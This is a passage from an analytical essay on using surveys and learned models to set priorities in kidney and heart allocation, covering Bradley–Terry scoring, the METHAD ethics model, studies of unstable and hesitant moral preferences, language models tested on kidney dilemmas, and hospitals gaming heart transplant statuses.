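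The team recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant named four features that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The researchers discarded features that the national algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept the categories that more people supported than opposed.

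| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from the kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The counts fell sharply after the third category, so the team used only the first three. The counts measure what came to mind, not what people would approve. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count, and people who never thought of criminal records might have endorsed using them if asked.

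The researchers then reduced each category to two alternatives. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight profiles and 28 pairs. Another 289 participants each chose which patient in every pair should get a single kidney, producing 8,092 choices. Half the participants saw the patients' positions on the screen swapped, to balance out any effect of position.

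### From choices to scores

The team used the Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical method for contests between two players. Each patient i has a score p_i, and the chance that a participant chooses i over j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

In the paper's example, 100 people judge each pair of patients from a group of three, A, B and C. They choose A over B 63 times, A over C 72 times, and B over C 58 times. A therefore wins 135 contests, B wins 95 and C wins 70. The best-fitting scores make each patient's expected number of wins equal the actual number.

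One way to find the scores is to start everyone at 1 and update repeatedly. Each patient's new score is their number of wins divided by a sum over their opponents, where each opponent contributes 100 divided by the two patients' combined scores. The first round gives 1.35, 0.95 and 0.70, which can be rescaled to 1, 0.70 and 0.52 because only the ratios matter. After the same rescaling, the next round gives 1, 0.62 and 0.44, and the scores settle at 1, 0.57 and 0.40. They imply that A beats B with probability 1 / 1.57, or 64%, close to the observed 63%. The fit is not exact because two free ratios must account for three percentages.

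The scores from the real survey follow, with "light" and "heavy" referring to drinking. The team estimated them in two ways. The direct method estimates a separate score for each profile. The attribute-based method estimates one effect each for age, drinking and cancer, then combines these effects into a score for each profile.

| Profile | Chosen when shown | Direct score | Attribute-based score, as printed | Attribute-based score, realigned |
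|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 70, light, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 70, light, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
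| 70, heavy, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

As printed in both the preprint and the journal version, Freedman (2020), the two methods rank six of the eight profiles differently, but the attribute-based column is probably misaligned. The attribute-based method adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so each attribute multiplies the score. If heavy drinking multiplies a healthy 30-year-old's score by 0.291 and cancer multiplies it by 0.132, a 30-year-old with both should score 0.038. The printed score is 0.089, and 0.038 appears one row higher, beside the healthy 70-year-old.

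The numbers fit if the column lists the profiles by identification number while the rows list them by popularity. Once the column is realigned with the rows, the effects are 0.089 for being 70, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.291 for cancer, and the other four scores equal the correct products to every printed digit. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but a coincidence is very unlikely.

After realignment, both methods rank all eight profiles identically. The apparent error does not affect the results of the study's simulations, which used the direct scores. But anyone who copied the attribute-based column into an algorithm would rank heavy drinkers above otherwise similar patients with a history of skin cancer, the reverse of what participants chose. The agreement between the methods also suggests that one effect per attribute describes the average choices fairly well, though not perfectly,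 because in the direct scores heavy drinking divides a patient's score by about 6 to 10, depending on age and cancer.

A patient with a score of 1 would be chosen over a patient with a score of 0.236 about 81% of the time. The scores measure how widely people share a preference, which may itself be weak. Freedman and colleagues point out that these scores do not make saving the first patient four times as important. If every participant thought one patient very slightly more deserving, they would all choose that patient, and the model would estimate an unlimited gap between the two scores.

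### Using the scores only to break ties

An exchange has to choose swaps that do not overlap, since a donor can give only one kidney. The swaps can be cycles of patient-donor pairs, or chains that start with a donor who has no patient. Cycles have to be short because the operations take place simultaneously, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

The team used an integer programme, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. For each possible cycle or chain c, x_c is 1 if the exchange uses it and 0 if it does not. The first run finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, Q. The second run then solves this problem:

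maximise the sum over c of x_c × (total score of the patients in c)

subject to: the sum over c of x_c × (number of patients in c) ≥ Q, and no pair appears in more than one chosen cycle or chain.

If a patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients with type B each have a type A donor, the first pair can swap with either of the others but not both. The exchange then has two possible ways to arrange two transplants. If the type B patients are a 30-year-old light drinker with a history of cancer (score 0.236) and a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker (score 0.103), the second run chooses the light drinker. A swap that helped three patients would be chosen over either option, whatever the scores. The researchers limited the role of the scores in this way because participants had never compared different numbers of patients.

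They tested the scores in 20 simulations of five years each. The simulated patients resembled those in the American exchange where data allowed, and half of the proposed matches failed, as many do in practice. The algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs overall, with or without the scores. Without them, it matched about 62% of patients in every profile. With them, it matched patients in the top profile nearly twice as often as those in the bottom one, and because the total was the same, the favoured patients gained at the expense of the others.

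Nearly all of this effect was on pairs in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. These pairs are hard to match because, as with lungs, a type O patient needs a type O organ, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms, because the exchange could usually match them anyway.

The order of the profiles mattered much more than the size of their scores. When the team replaced the scores with numbers that fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, keeping the order, the matches hardly changed. Size could matter in principle, for example if one solution treats the top and bottom profiles and another treats the second and third. The first solution has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.340, but the second has the higher total under the new numbers, 1.997 to 1.993. Cases like this must have been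 rare in the simulations, or else their effects cancelled out.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights. Their participants may not represent the population and had no expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. A real exchange would also need to account for more than two ages. The researchers expect the effect to remain concentrated in hard-to-match pairs with better weights and real patients. This seems plausible because the concentration follows from where ties occur.

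### A clinical ethics adviser

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the decisions of clinical ethics committees. They rejected public surveys as training data because no survey could capture the detail of a real case, and court rulings because law and ethics sometimes conflict. Their prototype, METHAD, advises whether to give one patient a treatment, but does not choose between patients.

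METHAD is also a hybrid. Its designers encoded three of the four principles of medical ethics proposed by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for autonomy. The user enters 20 facts about the case. Each principle raised its own difficulties.

For beneficence, METHAD's user enters the likely gain in life expectancy and quality of life, and the probability of each. Quality of life is subjective, and outsiders often underestimate it for people with disabilities, so the designers let staff choose a questionnaire suited to the illness. An extra month also means more to some patients than others, so the user enters what would happen without treatment and marks on a sliding scale whether the patient prefers a longer life or a better one.

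To assess non-maleficence, METHAD requires the size and probability of any loss and the patient's willingness to take the risk. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide on four levels, although doctors usually treat it as present or absent. If capacity is impaired, the user also indicates how well any advance directive fits the situation and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, the recommendation should depend only on benefit and harm.

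These facts feed into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts joined by weighted connections. To update each concept, the software multiplies the value of every incoming concept by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the values settle. The final output runs from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour. Ethicists helped choose the concepts and connections. A genetic algorithm found the weights by starting with random sets, keeping those that came closest to the right answers, and combining and altering them over many generations.

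The data consisted of 69 cases from published collections, along with slightly altered copies. Where a collection gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide. METHAD agreed with these answers in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. The drop is not surprising, because the map has 54 connections and each training set contained only about 46 of the original cases. The test figure is hard to interpret without knowing how evenly the answers were divided. If 60% of the cases had the same answer, a program that always gave it would be right 60% of the time. Test agreement ranged from 92% on patients' refusals of treatment to 27% on mental health, which had only three cases. It was 60% on futile treatment.

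In one early error, METHAD's output was 0.3 to 0.6 too high in favour of treating competent patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. To see how this can happen in a simplified model, suppose the output is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is 4 times the benefit minus w times the refusal. With a benefit of 0.9, a full refusal and w = 2, the output is 0.83, so the advice is to treat. With w = 4 it is 0.40, narrowly against. Most ethicists treat a competent refusal as decisive, but in a weighted sum it is decisive only if its weight exceeds the largest possible weighted benefit. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding more training cases in which autonomy is decisive. A fixed rule that put competent refusal first would have been more reliable.

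The team left out the fourth principle, justice, which matters most for allocation. They found no agreement on whether a fair distribution should protect individual freedom, serve the community, give equal access or produce the greatest total well-being. Health systems also differ on this, so any choice would have built one country's politics into the model.

### Whether a popular priority is a just one

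In the kidney survey, the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker scores higher than the healthy 70-year-old light drinker, and the model implies that about 60% of choices would favour the younger patient. The older patient could accept that figure and still ask why other people's preferences make it fair to lose the kidney. The public might also have supported the social worth criteria that Seattle's committees applied to dialysis. Meier and colleagues trained their model on committee decisions, which replaces the public's preferences with those of professionals, and they concede that even these decisions are not morally objective.

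Freedman and colleagues' partial reply is that people constrain the model before it learns anything. The number of transplants takes priority, and participants decide which attributes the model may use. A model cannot learn to favour one race from descriptions that never mention race, although the researchers accept that subtler bias may remain.

The first constraint keeps the total number of transplants the same but doesn't protect patients with the lowest scores. Breaking ties by score can greatly reduce the chance that an older heavy drinker with a hard-to-match blood type gets a kidney.

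The filter on attributes is weaker than it looks because it is a poll of the participants. Criminal record passed by 9 votes to 4 and contribution to society by 7 to 3, and the model omits them only because few people mentioned them. If the researchers had used every category that passed, the algorithm would have ranked patients partly by social worth, which the AMA's code forbids. The filter excluded race because most participants found it unacceptable, but participants with different prejudices might have accepted it.

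The filter also cannot control the reasons behind a choice. One participant may pass over the heavy drinker because the new kidney might fail sooner, and another because the patient seems to deserve the illness. Both choices affect the score equally, although prognosis is a widely accepted reason for giving someone lower priority and blame is much more disputed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg recognise a similar problem with age, which may stand in for life expectancy, and suggest varying the two separately. The eight profiles in the kidney study give no separate information about prognosis, so nobody can tell which reason produced the result.

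There is still a good case for asking the public. Somebody has to choose the weights, and Freedman and colleagues describe the existing methods of setting them in kidney exchanges as often opaque and ad hoc. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the public pays for public hospitals, so people have some right to have their values represented. They treat corrected judgements as evidence of what is right and do not claim that a majority makes it right. This is reasonable, but the evidence is only as good as the corrections for ignorance, confusion and bias, and the kidney study's only correction was to leave out certain attributes.

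The filter would be more effective if its content did not come from the survey. A legislature or professional body could exclude social worth in advance, so that no majority of respondents could bring it back. Surveys could help with narrower questions that have several defensible answers, such as how many years of waiting should offset a given difference in expected survival. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest a similar division for critical care and other scarce resources. Some principles, such as treating the sickest first, would be fixed, and others would be learned from representative surveys of the people affected. Designers would still have to justify the fixed principles by argument.

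## What learned models of moral judgement leave out

Training a model on people's choices between patients means assuming that those people would give the same answers next week, that each of them combines a patient's attributes in one fixed way, and that they have a preference in every case. Researchers have tested these assumptions with kidney dilemmas like those in the kidney-exchange survey, mostly on lay people recruited online.

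### The same question, twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs, three designed to be easy and three to be hard, appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their attributes to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second.

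This was one of the hard pairs in the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

The researchers defined stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient whom the participant chose more often. In the second study it averaged over 99% on each easy pair, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the hard ones. Participants therefore went against their own usual choice in 12% to 14% of their answers to hard pairs. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across both studies, but its tables support 10% to 14%.)

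These percentages make the answers look steadier than they were, because the measure cannot fall below 50%. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 presentations would score about 59% on average. A more useful figure for a designer who surveys people only once is how often two answers by the same person to the same question differ. The published averages and standard deviations imply that this happened about one time in five on the hard pairs. On a hard pair, some people's answers were no more consistent than coin tosses, while others gave the same answer every time. Only five of the 52 people were fully consistent on all six pairs.

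Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Excluding quick answers did not raise stability, and on all three hard pairs people took longer when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair). The number of differences between the patients explained little, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes.

Difficulty was more clearly linked to stability. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and found that choices were less stable when the estimated gap between the two patients was smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the hard pairs. Some of this correlation is built in, because the fitted answers include the unstable ones, which pull the estimated gap towards zero. But the longer response times also suggest that people changed their answers because the choice was close.

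Close cases are the most informative for learning a person's weights, but they are also the ones people answer least reliably. If a participant always prefers a patient who would gain 20 years to one who would gain five, the answer reveals little about how much extra waiting would reverse the choice. Active learning, a method that picks each new question to be as informative as possible, can therefore lead a survey towards those close cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers should first consider how much they expect people's answers to vary.

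Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same participant made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable because each model learned from only about 60 answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated participants who applied one fixed rule without error, and models of these participants agreed on 88.6% of pairs. The difference of nine percentage points is evidence that real participants' priorities shifted between sessions.

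Models of different participants agreed on 73.4% of pairs, so people appeared to agree with themselves only about six percentage points more than with other participants. This gap probably understates how consistent people are. The researchers trained the models for comparing different people on all of each participant's sessions, so errors from small samples lowered agreement less than they did for models of single sessions.

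The participants had nothing at stake. Transplant doctors or patients might answer more consistently, but a survey of the general public would recruit people much like the participants.

### Thresholds and shortcuts

Surveys record which patient people choose but not how they decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about their reasoning. The interviewees imagined they sat on a hospital committee writing allocation rules. They discussed which attributes should matter, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained each choice. Two of the pairs came from the stability study. One of these was the pair in the table above, and 14 of the 20 interviewees chose Patient A.

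One interviewee who chose Patient A treated having one dependant and having two as equivalent, reasoning that any child who loses a parent suffers enormously. The interviewee also dismissed a two-year difference in waiting as small, and based the decision on the five extra years of life. Others went down a mental list of attributes until they reached an important one with a large enough difference, or gave each patient a point for each advantage. Most said they were doing something close to assigning weights, but they could give only rough ones.

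Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or applied an attribute in some other non-linear way. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several therefore gave weight to waiting time only when it reached that range. For some, the importance of one attribute also depended on another. Two thought having children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young.

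A linear score, which adds a fixed number of points for each unit of each attribute, cannot reproduce a threshold. Suppose someone puts a patient who has waited at least five years ahead of one who has not, and otherwise chooses the patient who would gain more years of life. Suppose also that a linear score gives two invented patients, Leila and Owen, one point for each year of life they would gain and half a point for each year they have waited. Their expected gain stays the same while they wait.

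| | Leila | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 12 | 15 |
| Years waited, today | 4 | 1 |
| Years waited, in two years' time | 6 | 3 |
| Linear score today | 14 | 15.5 |
| Linear score in two years' time | 15 | 16.5 |

The threshold rule chooses Owen today and Leila in two years. The linear score chooses Owen on both dates. Raising its weight on waiting to two points a year makes it choose Leila on both dates, by 20 to 17 and by 24 to 21. Leila has always waited three years longer than Owen, so the gap between their linear scores stays the same. Every linear score therefore gets at least one of the two choices wrong.

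Designers who know where a threshold or a curve belongs can put it into a score by hand, as the lung committee did with urgency. However, people set their thresholds at different points, and a survey with only two values for each attribute, such as ages 30 and 70 in the kidney-exchange study, cannot detect a threshold.

A linear model may still predict most choices well. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which 132 people each chose between the patients in 40 pairs. The researchers fitted several models to half of each person's answers. For the median participant, the best simple models, which used linear weights, gave the remaining answers a typical probability of about 63%. A small neural network, which can represent thresholds, gave them about 61%. Twenty answers are very little data for training a network to represent a threshold, so this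 is weak evidence that thresholds are rare. But the results show that a model can predict choices tolerably well without reproducing the reasoning behind them.

Four of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds during the conversation. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some wanted more information that might have changed their choice. People's explanations are an imperfect guide to what drives their decisions, and the interview itself may have prompted some of the changes. But a person who changes a view for a reason has learned something, and a model that averaged the earlier and later views would not represent either of them.

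### When people would rather flip a coin

Many surveys make participants choose a patient. To find out what this hides, McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups the same 15 questions about who should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could instead flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

Analysts often assume that a coin flip means the patients are about equal. If that were true, they could leave the flips out, or count each as half a vote for each patient, without distorting the result. The researchers tested this by comparing the share of votes for the more popular patient in each question.

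| | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83.4% |
| Coin allowed, flips left out | 88.7% |
| Coin allowed, each flip counted as two half-votes | 77.3% |

Both treatments give results that differ from the forced choices by a statistically significant amount. If the two groups were otherwise alike, forced choice would have turned about 71% of the coin flips into votes for the more popular patient. Many people therefore leaned towards one patient but still preferred to leave the decision to chance.

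McElfresh and colleagues describe a case in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin if they are allowed to. A forced-choice survey would therefore record near-unanimous support for the lighter drinker, even though most people would not let one drink a week decide who gets a kidney. In the kidney-exchange study, a weak preference like this one could produce a very large gap between the patients' scores.

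The researchers then modelled several reasons for flipping the coin. Each model gives a score S to each of the three possible answers (patient A, patient B or the coin), and the chance of an answer is

P(answer) = e^S(answer) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B) + e^S(coin)).

In the simplest model, a patient's value u is a weighted sum of age, drinking and dependants. The score for choosing A is u(A) − u(B), the score for choosing B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for flipping the coin is a threshold estimated for each person. With a threshold of 1, a person flips the coin 57% of the time when the patients' values differ by 0.2, and 12% when they differ by 3. The other models change the scores to represent different reasons.

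The researchers tested the models on a second group of 132 people, who each answered 40 questions with the coin available. They excluded 26 people who never used it.

| People flip the coin when | Participants whom this model predicted best |
|---|---|
| the patients are nearly equal | 29 |
| both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| the patients are very different | 11 |
| both patients have weak claims | 8 |
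| neither patient is better on every attribute | 0 |

A neural network best predicted the answers of 30 of the other 36 participants, an ordinary choice model those of five, and random guessing those of one. Each comparison between models used only 20 test answers, so chance must have decided some of the comparisons. The result for very different patients is especially hard to interpret, because it is not obvious why anyone would flip a coin when one patient's claim is much stronger. Still, near-equality was the best explanation for only 27% of participants, so it is unsafe to treat every coin flip as a tie.

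### Feedback that changes the judge

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight. Several wanted a person to make the final decision. Another participant liked the idea of following the computer's answer and not having to feel guilty. Leaving the decision to a person is less of a safeguard if the computer's advice changes what that person believes.

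Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a fictitious AI. Participants first answered 14 questions about who deserves a kidney. Some then read that, according to an AI model, they cared more about patients' life expectancy than about patients' dependants, and others read the reverse. The researchers had assigned these assessments at random, and a control group received none. Everyone then chose between the patients in 20 pairs.

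In the first experiment, with 322 participants, people who read assessments describing them as caring more about life expectancy then favoured patients with longer life expectancy. In the second, with 369 participants, assessments attributed to expert psychologists had a stronger effect than those attributed to AI. People may therefore be responding to apparent expertise in general rather than to anything special about AI.

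The finding is a problem for the adviser that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose, which would prompt surgeons to reconsider choices that differ from a model of their own earlier judgements. If people can adopt a description of their values that researchers made up, a surgeon who changes a decision to match the model's prediction has not shown that the prediction was right. If developers then retrained the model on the surgeon's later decisions, they would be counting its mistakes as evidence of the surgeon's values. The experiment does not show that experienced surgeons are as easy to influence, so developers should test such an adviser on them with deliberately wrong predictions.

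### Language models on the same questions

Large language models will answer moral questions without any training on kidney choices, so they might seem to make a survey unnecessary. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the questions from several of these human studies to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have superseded all nine, so a hospital cannot use the results to predict how a current model would behave.

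When more than 90% of people chose the same patient in a pair, the models did too. On contested pairs from the stability study, most of the models often chose the patient whom only a minority of people had chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

The researchers also used the eight profiles from the kidney-exchange survey. Every model ranked the same two profiles highest and the same two lowest as people had, but in several models a single attribute decided nearly everything else. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, generally putting age ahead of drinking but tending to favour a healthy 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

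Some of these priorities depended on how the researchers asked the questions. In the main experiment, each model could see its previous answers. When the researchers removed those answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. On a simpler set of 14 pairs, changing the order of the questions reversed Gemini 2.0 Flash's choice in 43% of pairs but none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices. Nearly all the reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependants.

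Another apparent instability is probably an error in the data. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On the same two pairs of patients, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and both DeepSeek models chose one patient at a temperature of 1 and the other at both 0 and 2. Raising and lowering the randomness are unlikely to have had the same effect in four different models. More likely, the patients in those two pairs switched places between one set of runs and the other.

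When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as an option, the models almost never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Even in the forced-choice version, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from the models, depending on the model.

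The researchers defend comparing many people with repeated answers from one model by arguing that a hospital system would consult one model repeatedly. The comparison may seem unfair, since a single person might also give the same answer every time, but the defence is good where the model would influence policy or advise many doctors. A single firm answer would then replace a range of opinions, and the doctors would see no sign that people disagree about the case.

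Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired answers, reduced some of these differences. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, then tested them on another ten answers from each person. Qwen-3-14B improved most.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 58.0% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
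| Coin allowed | 45.2% | 65.8% | 64.4% |

The figures are the share of people's answers that each model predicted correctly. A decision tree is a classical model that classifies cases using a series of yes-or-no questions about their attributes, and a short one is easy to read. The decision tree predicted about as well as the fine-tuned language model, so these results give no reason to prefer the language model for this task. No model could have predicted every answer, because people disagree with each other and are sometimes inconsistent in their own answers.

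Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips fell on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. If people flipped in about 30% of their answers, as in the first survey by McElfresh and colleagues, a model that flipped at random would get about 70% of its flips wrong. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned very little about when people hesitate.

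### Noise and hesitation

A developer can reasonably average inconsistent answers when the cause is noise, such as a misread number or a habit of choosing the patient on the left. If a participant chooses Patient A 19 times out of 20, the other answer was probably a slip, and a model should ignore it. But a participant who chooses each patient ten times may think the two claims are equally strong.

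A survey that asks each question once cannot distinguish hesitation from disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose Patient A over Patient B. Perhaps 60 people would always choose A and 40 would always choose B, or perhaps all 100 are torn, each with a 60% chance of choosing A. A Bradley–Terry model would give Patient A the same score relative to Patient B in either case. If the researchers repeated the question, nobody would change their answer in the first case, but about 48% would in the second.

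In the stability study, answers about one pair of patients split almost evenly, with 52.9% for one patient and 47.1% for the other. If everyone had been equally torn, average stability would have been about 59%, but it was 86.4%. Most of the split therefore came from people with fairly firm and opposite views. Averaging their answers would produce a near-tie, although few of them considered the choice close.

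People can also hesitate for different reasons, which call for different responses. If they lack a relevant fact, researchers should supply it and ask again. If they change their minds after thinking of a new reason, the later judgement has a better claim to represent them than an average of their judgements. If they simply do not want to be responsible for the decision, the hospital still has to make it, and their reluctance is not evidence about which patient has the stronger claim. All of this is uncertainty about values, and it can remain even when survival predictions are perfect.

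When people hesitate because they think two patients' claims are nearly equal, a model should preserve that hesitation. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time and still be consistent. But the choice matters to the patients, and neither should miss out on a kidney because of the day someone answered a survey. A deliberate lottery would give both a known chance.

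The kidney-exchange algorithm does not allow for this, because a slight preference among participants can decide a tie just as a strong one can. A designer could instead treat two patients as tied whenever the model predicts that between 40% and 60% of choices would favour the first. The healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker and the healthy 70-year-old light drinker would then draw lots, since the model predicts that just under 60% of choices would favour the younger patient. The width of this range would be another moral choice. The designer would also need to ask people the same question more than once and let them answer by choosing a coin flip, because a score near 50% can mean that people are firmly divided, not that they think the patients' claims are equal.

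## Testing a rule before adopting it

A rule can have effects that nobody intended, however carefully its designers choose their priorities. The lung score's blood-type scale and Stanford's vaccine formula both had problems that became obvious only in use. Researchers can look for such problems earlier by running a proposed rule on past patients' records. American heart allocation shows both the value and the limits of this method. Hospitals seem to have changed how they treated patients after the rules last changed, and a test on past records can miss that kind of response.

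### Six statuses and the balloon pump

On 18 October 2018 the OPTN replaced its three urgency classes for adult heart candidates with six statuses, of which Status 1 is the most urgent. Under this fixed rule, a candidate's status depends largely on treatment. ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, usually means Status 1. A balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help a weak heart, usually means Status 2. A durable left ventricular assist device (LVAD), an implanted pump for long-term use, usually means Status 4. Among candidates who met the standard criteria, 72% of those in Status 1 had ECMO and 66% of those in Status 2 had a balloon pump (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*). Hospitals can also request a higher status as an exception. The match run sorts candidates into tiers by status,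 distance and blood type, then ranks them within each tier by waiting time, longest first.

A patient's treatment is a reasonable sign of how much danger they are in, since doctors generally keep the riskiest devices for the sickest patients. But the doctor who chooses the device also knows how it will affect the patient's priority. Cardiovascular Business' *Do hospitals have too much control over who receives heart transplants?* reports that in 2016 the OPTN acknowledged that the three-class system seemed to encourage hospitals to overuse intensive treatments such as high-dose heart stimulants. The 2018 rules therefore required evidence of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, for the top statuses.

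After the rule changed, the share of patients supported by a balloon pump while waiting for a heart rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) cite this figure from earlier research as evidence of what they call the device game. The rise is good evidence that practice changed, but it does not show how much of the change was gaming. If the figures count only patients who received a heart, some of the rise would have happened even if doctors had used no more pumps than before, because the new rule moved patients with pumps up the list. Some doctors may also have had sound medical reasons for using more pumps.

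The statuses also rank danger imperfectly. *The accuracy of initial U.S. heart transplant candidate rankings* found that status at listing had a concordance of 0.67. Candidates in Statuses 4 and 6 survived about equally well, and those in Status 5 did worse than those in Status 4. William Parker, a University of Chicago doctor who worked on the study, told Medscape in *Novel Strategy Could Improve Heart Transplant Allocation* that most Status 5 patients have kidney failure and also need a kidney. The leaders of the national heart committee replied that six tiers work well and separate the most urgent patients better than three did, which can be true even if the ranking is imperfect.

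### Replay and simulation

A replay re-ranks the candidates in past donors' match runs under a new rule and compares the new order with the original. It needs few assumptions, because the candidates, their test results and their devices all come from the records. But it treats each match run separately. If the new rule would have given Monday's heart to another candidate, the replay does not remove that candidate from Friday's list or put Monday's actual recipient back on it.

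Suppose two donor hearts arrive two weeks apart, and only two candidates, Alma and Brian, can use them. Without a transplant, Alma has a 30% risk of dying within six weeks and Brian has a 10% risk. The old rule ranks Brian first because he has a balloon pump, while the new rule ranks Alma first. For simplicity, assume that both survive until the second heart arrives and that their risks do not change.

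| | Ranked first for heart 1 | Ranked first for heart 2 | Average risk of those ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, as it happened | Brian, 10% | Alma, 30% | 20% |
| Replay of the new rule | Alma, 30% | Alma, 30% | 30% |
| New rule in actual use | Alma, 30% | Brian, 10% | 20% |

The replay ranks Alma first for both hearts, although she needs only one. In actual use, Alma and Brian would each receive a heart under either rule. The new rule would still prevent more deaths, because Alma is more likely than Brian to die during the two-week wait between hearts (about 11% against 3.5%, if each has a constant death rate). Treating her first would prevent about 0.08 deaths on average. That figure depends on the time between hearts, which the replay leaves out.

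A simulation follows the waiting list over time. Donors and patients arrive, patients die or get worse, hospitals accept or decline offers, and each transplant changes the next match run. Researchers can then estimate deaths and years of life under each rule. To do so, they have to model events that never happened, such as the later health of a patient who received a heart in reality but not in the simulation. They usually also assume that hospitals will treat patients and respond to offers as they did under the old rule.

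Replaying past cases under a new rule also assumes that hospitals won't change their behavior in response to it. In a 2019 study, Parker recoded past heart candidates into the six new statuses and found that the benefit of transplants became more even between hospitals. UChicago Medicine's *Hospitals given latitude to select heart transplant candidates* notes that the analysis could not account for hospitals adapting to the new system. For example, a patient whose record showed no balloon pump had none in the recoded data, even if a doctor working under the new rule would have inserted one.

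### The US Candidate Risk Score

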